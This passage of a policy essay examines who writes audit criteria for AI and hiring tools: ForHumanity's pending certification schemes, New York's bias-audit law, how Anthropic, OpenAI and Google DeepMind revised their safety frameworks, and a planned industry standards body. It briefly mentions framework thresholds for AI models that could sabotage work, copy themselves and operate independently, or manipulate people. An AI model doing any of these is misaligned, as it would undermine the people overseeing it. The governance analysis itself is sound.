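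In the EU, a national regulator approves criteria for use in its own country. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, approves criteria for a European seal, as it explained in an opinion on the Europrivacy scheme (EDPB, 2026). The board also gives opinions on national regulators' draft decisions.

ForHumanity's own undated pages describe three applications. They include its *Children's Code*, which covers online services that children are likely to use, and a scheme it has submitted to "European Data Authorities".

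| Scheme | Submitted to | Status according to ForHumanity |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, version 2.6 | ICO | "in progress" |
| UK Children's Code, version 1.6 | ICO | "waiting for approval by ICO" |
| EU data protection, controllers only | European data authorities | Not yet approved ("If approved…") |

The regulators' lists are consistent with this but don't prove it. The A–H part of the ICO's register names three approved schemes, none of them ForHumanity's, but the official titles of ForHumanity's two British schemes begin with "UK", so they would probably appear later in the register. The EDPB's *Certification* page lists eight opinions on certification criteria between December 2024 and April 2026. None concerns ForHumanity, so national regulators probably did not bring any of its schemes to the EDPB for an opinion in that period.

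Most likely, ForHumanity has submitted the schemes and no regulator has approved them, although the volunteers began drafting in August 2020. There is no sign of a rejection either. Without approval, the charity can still change the criteria itself, so the outside check that its rules provide for hasn't yet taken effect.

A long wait doesn't prove that the criteria are poor. Professional certifiers also have to make extensive changes. According to PPC Land's *European board requires 26 changes to German data privacy certification*, a German regulator submitted criteria from the certification company TÜV NORD CERT in April 2025, and the EDPB replied in July with 26 recommendations. Regulators also approve schemes that companies don't own. The EDPB's *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks* register includes one owned by a German association, the Competence Centre Trusted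 Cloud.

ForHumanity's scheme for children may face other obstacles. Under the ICO's guidance, a scheme that resembles an approved one has to offer "added value", and the ICO has already approved an Age Appropriate Design Certification Scheme, which appears to cover the same code as ForHumanity's. ForHumanity also won't certify a company under its children's scheme unless the company has a UK GDPR certificate, so a hold-up in the UK GDPR scheme could delay the children's scheme too.

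The content of ForHumanity's UK GDPR scheme might also raise questions for a reviewer, but this is a guess, not an account of what the ICO has told the charity. The scheme is open to organisations of any size but requires an algorithmic risk committee, an ethics committee and a children's data committee. The ICO wants criteria that even very small businesses can use, and it says a scheme can't focus solely on rules about management. A firm with five employees would struggle to fill three committees, although ForHumanity's audit manual lets a senior officer stand in for the ethics committee.

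Another likely question is scope. The company being audited chooses which of its systems the audit covers, and ForHumanity makes it responsible for including all the necessary ones. The ICO expects a scheme to require reasons for any exclusions. New York's experience shows that such a choice can matter a great deal.

### New York's missing audits

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules after two rounds of public comment, so the law is evidence about audit criteria in use but not about volunteer drafting.

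The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio. In the earlier hiring example, the women's impact ratio would be 0.70, and the employer could comply just by publishing that number.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published audit reports and notices to applicants. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers in case the search had missed something. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

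Nobody can tell whether 95% of the employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

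*Null Compliance* takes its title from the problem that a missing report can't be counted as a violation. The employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might have put the report where the students couldn't find it. Eighteen reports would mean 9% compliance if 200 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 90% if only 20 did. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The study would help most if it established how many employers use these tools.

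Employers also had reason to hide bad results. The city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case under federal law, where 0.8 is a common rule of thumb. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell short, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

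Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish and only one of the other 50 does, 98% of the published audits will look good. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove this had happened, but they did find that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

### One problem or seventeen

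Weak enforcement gave employers little reason to change their minds. The city relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know which software has assessed them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Many applicants could therefore have had a problem even if the city received few complaints.

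The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. If those problems were at 17 different companies and included the one the city found, the two reviews agreed on only half the companies, with a kappa of about 0.06.

According to the state auditors, city staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so that number doesn't show that the rules were unclear. Even well-written criteria can't produce consistent verdicts if one reviewer doesn't apply them properly. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* tells employers to expect stronger enforcement.

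Employers' discretion and weak enforcement could thus explain the low number of audits, even if the method of measuring bias were perfect. An employer free to withhold its report could do so regardless of the formula used for the impact ratio. To judge the criteria, researchers have to look at what the published audits measured.

### What the published audits measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in 44 reports, and concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias. One problem is missing data. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.80. But if another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide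 a ratio below 0.8.

The measure also may not match how employers use the tool. For software that gives scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

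Combining data from different jobs can hide bias too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between the ratio for a single position and the ratio for all positions together. The city's worked example appears to merge everything, even across employers. This invented case shows the effect:

| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
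|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 126 of 300 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 180 of 500 (36%) | 154 of 500 (31%) | 0.86 |

Women fare badly in selection for both jobs, but the combined figure is above 0.8 because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Two auditors who followed the city's example exactly would both report 0.86, so kappa would be perfect, but the result would still mislead applicants. Checking whether auditors agree can reveal that criteria are unclear, but not that they measure the wrong thing.

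In other places the rules leave too much open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor or a standards body must decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Volunteers could fill such gaps, for example by requiring a separate ratio for each job.

Part of New York's problem began with the drafting. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of public comments on the rules, which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of the tools the law covers. That definition gives employers discretion over whether their tools are covered, which makes missing audits hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This would leave employers less room to opt out, but it might still miss software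 that writes a paragraph about each applicant without giving a score.

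## The record of criteria written by AI companies

New York let employers decide whether its audit rules applied to them. AI developers that write their own safety frameworks also decide whether the rules apply to them, what to test, how much danger to accept and when to change the text. An audited company could hardly get that much control over a volunteer group or a standards committee. The evidence on how these criteria change is unusually good because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes old versions of its framework and a log of changes.

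### How a company-written framework works

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a basic design. Each company describes dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each. Staff test new models, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include automatic filters on conversations and measures to stop thieves from copying the model.

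Anthropic's experts set out their assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

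The same two officers propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. About once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were good.

Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as California's in separate compliance documents, so an auditor hired under the Illinois audit duty might work from a different text than the one critics argue about.

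### Three commitments through nine versions

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required a full round of tests at least every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing. That is plausible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but the change loosened the requirement by much more than a three-day delay justified.

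Anthropic reported four lapses that year. In response to three of them, it changed the policy's wording in ways that would have allowed most of what its staff had done. In 2026 it replaced the testing schedule with the Risk Reports and a requirement to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The new arrangement is hard to compare with the old interval, but the publication requirement is stricter.

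The best-known commitment was Anthropic's promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, loosened that promise by making it depend on what competitors do. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which changed only the wording, because a company can always stop its own work.

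In 2024 Anthropic made its criteria stricter by adding a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and in 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. The lower level was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that level, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

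Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research, but a new threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work covers some of the same danger. A model now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

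In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the second test is not met when AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, progress would look steady and the threshold would not be crossed, even though AI was doing a great deal of the work. Anthropic argued that steady progress gives no sign of the runaway acceleration it is worried about, but it chose the less demanding of two possible readings. The choice matters because an outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a model is past this threshold and the public report leaves out important information.

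Other changes went in both directions.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can copy itself and operate independently triggers more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards | Looser |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A written argument that a model is far from the threshold replaces tests chosen in advance | Less specific |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The main security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders, not only those working for a state | Looser |
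| 3.2 (April 2026) | The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of everyone with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Stricter, though it already did this |

Duties to report and accept review have mostly become stricter, while duties to hold back or protect a model have mostly become looser. Counting the rows would hide this, just as counting mandatory criteria can hide a downgrade.

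Anthropic relaxed the insider rule eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that security standard. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from ordinary users who got around the filters. This may be right, but the timing looks bad because Anthropic would soon have had to meet the original rule.

Researchers at the AI policy centre GovAI first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The company weakened promises about future models, including a promise of much stronger security, which it turned into a recommendation for the whole industry.

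### What happens if a competitor is careless

Anthropic's policy has always had an escape clause, which has become broader. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

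Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one reader objected that employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies. Both accounts fit the documents, which included the exception but made the headline promise much more prominent.

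Under the current version, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is acting safely, it will delay until it at least matches them on safety. Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, when safeguards are likely to be under the most pressure. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation exists.

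It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the exception easier for outsiders to examine than a private decision would be, but OpenAI still decides whether it has met them. In the February 2025 version of its own framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures.

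Anthropic says it made the change because, if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument works if a pause would not slow the others and Anthropic is more careful than they are. But every developer can make the same argument. If three companies each promise to pause only when the other two do, any one of them can release the others from their promises by refusing to pause.

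Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word and now expect no safety effort from it that would interfere much with its business. Anthropic has since done better than they expected. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had voluntarily delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence that Anthropic is willing to slow down for safety, but customers and auditors can't rely on a voluntary delay in advance.

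### OpenAI removed persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, covered four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously and persuasion. Persuasion meant that a model could change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion, and OpenAI said it would handle it through its usage rules and other policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers much of the same risk.

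OpenAI's change was looser and Google DeepMind's was stricter, at least within the frameworks. Both companies had competent staff and access to similar research, so at least one of them has probably misjudged the danger. On a shared committee, they would have had to debate their disagreement. Under separate frameworks, an auditor could find both companies fully compliant even if their models were equally manipulative.

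OpenAI also changed its release rule, which in the 2023 text allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 text requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a model with high capability. This is mostly a rewording, since the earlier rule also took safeguards into account, but "sufficiently" leaves more to the company's judgement.

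### Why the companies do the writing

Companies can plausibly claim to know their models best. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes notes on unreleased models, which ForHumanity's volunteers couldn't test. Companies can also correct mistakes quickly. When readers noticed an ambiguity in version 3.0, Anthropic fixed it in 37 days. It published five versions between late February and early July 2026, whereas JTC 21 had been working on the European standards since 2023.

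Anthropic learned from testing that a fixed list of tests could miss new risks, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These problems would have been hard to foresee, and they are sound reasons to make the criteria more flexible. But flexible criteria can be harder to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a named test within three months, whereas two competent auditors could disagree about whether it has made a "strong argument" for safety.

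The objection to letting AI companies write the criteria is partly democratic. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions without political accountability. The companies' better technical knowledge doesn't answer this objection, because knowing how dangerous a model is doesn't entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should accept.

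Conflicts of interest are the more practical problem. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the outside reviewers are meant to reduce them, and Anthropic's rules for reviewers are strict. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company or share a home with one of its employees. But unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic largely decides whether one is required. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it sets itself, and judges its own progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company declared one of these goals met in October 2026. In a comparison Anthropic ran itself, its automated system for finding weaknesses in its filters had outperformed the participants in its public bug bounty.

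*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in AI regulation.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Independent graders have produced some of the best evidence of drift. SaferAI, a French non-profit that campaigns for better risk management, rates companies on a scale from 0 to 5. After Anthropic's October 2024 revision, SaferAI cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9, mainly because the new version replaced specific commitments with more general ones. The two scores are easier to compare because the same group gave both, though another grader might have valued the added flexibility.

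Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that companies could have made up much of the shortfall with known methods. Few companies specified how much risk they would tolerate in numbers or described what would make them pause development.

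The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI development, asks outside experts to grade companies' wider conduct. In July 2025 they gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. These grades are a useful check on grades for text, because a document can score well for clear and demanding promises that the company later drops. However, grades for conduct rely more on the experts' judgement and on what companies choose to disclose.

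### A standards authority run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to write some criteria together. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokers.

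Most details of the AI safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The companies have tentatively called the group the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no sign of a launch. The fullest account of the plan is a Chinese-language summary by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

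| | Plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents, carrying out voluntary commitments and certifying auditors | Unnamed sources |
| Members | Undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round of assessments | Unnamed sources |
| Funding | "Likely mostly" from industry | A July proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind |
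| Government role | No oversight at launch; split of testing work with the US government's AI testing centre undecided | Unnamed sources |
| Enforcement | Not set out | None |

The people the working group has discussed for the top posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list, so the list is weak evidence about who would be in charge.

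Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

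Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it fits Stigler's warning about rules that keep out smaller rivals, which is relevant here because this body would decide which models need assessment.

A body without federal oversight only weakly resembles FINRA. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

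Self-regulation of brokers went wrong even under SEC oversight. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept trading more expensive for investors. FINRA's predecessor had failed to stop it, and in 1996 the SEC concluded that dealers had too much influence over the organisation and made it reform. Public price data exposed the problem and a government agency had the power to force a change, but the planned AI body might have no comparable data or overseer.

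### AIUC-1 and the insurer's incentive

A company that doesn't build AI models can also own the criteria. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, owns AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. AIUC also arranges insurance for companies that use agents. Desai describes a joint offering with the American accountants' institute that combines AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and other controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests.

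Quarterly tests should catch some changes that an annual audit would miss. Insurance could also discourage lenient criteria. In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss, and a looser criterion would raise that to 3%. The change would cost the insurer an average of $50,000 a year, more than the extra $30,000 it would earn in certification fees.

This incentive disappears if the certified company doesn't buy the insurance, or if another insurer carries most of the risk. The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to a claim, so the insurer pays nothing if a hiring agent wrongly rejects a thousand applicants who never find out. AIUC's customers are the companies it certifies, so it has some of the same reasons to be lenient as any certifier that sponsors can choose.

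### Chemical plants that promised to improve

Industries wrote their own safety rules long before AI. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, chemical companies created a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The industry's main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. In its early years the code had no outside checks, and the association didn't expel members for breaking it.

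*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using data on about 3,600 facilities and 1,500 companies. It measured each plant's toxic emissions against the level expected for its size and type of business. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly.

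Companies choose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a later study and found that the code raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. But in separate work they found that it reduced accidents by roughly 70%, possibly because an explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, whereas gradual pollution mostly harms other people and is easier to overlook.

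If the same holds for AI, company-written criteria might work better against spectacular failures than against less visible ones, such as a hiring tool that treats women unfairly without anyone noticing. This is an inference from a very different industry, but it fits the existing frameworks, which concentrate on catastrophes.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

American nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO writes its own performance criteria and inspects each plant, usually about every two years, with a team that includes staff from other companies. It then rates the plant and shares the rating with the other companies' chief executives. A poor rating can raise the plant's insurance costs.

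The political scientist Joseph Rees called the operators "hostages of each other" in his 1994 book on INPO, because one serious accident could turn the public against them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could also shut plants down, and in 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after finding that staff had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left.

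Reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns in the years after INPO began, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to peer pressure. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but there was no such group of American nuclear plants outside INPO. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which may encourage operators to be candid, but people who live near a reactor have to trust the result without reading the reports.

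AI developers have some interest in each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation for all. But most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies and lost nothing by helping another plant. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a visiting inspector from Google would learn valuable secrets at OpenAI. The planned standards authority would also start without the backing of a regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

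### Which failures the company model avoids

Free-riding on the drafting is a small problem for company frameworks, because each developer pays for its own text and gets a document that fits its models. Others may copy it, but Anthropic has encouraged this from the beginning. Free-riding on compliance is a bigger problem, because competitors who ignore the rules benefit from a safer industry without giving up any sales. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is Olson's theory applied to compliance instead of drafting. A joint standards authority would bring back free-riding on the drafting too, since a developer outside it could use the published standards without helping to pay for them.

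Neglect is also unlikely to cause much drift while companies have the money and staff to revise their criteria. Frequent revision has instead caused drift from specific tests towards general arguments. Running the two-auditor test on the 2023 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy would show whether verdicts have become less consistent.

A company that writes the framework it is audited against controls it from the start and has no need to capture it. Several of Anthropic's revisions weakened its own duties. It published reasons for them, some of them good, but it had no obligation to answer objections before the new version took effect. Publishing each proposed change a month in advance, with replies to the main objections, would leave the company in charge but make it harder to justify a change with weak reasons.
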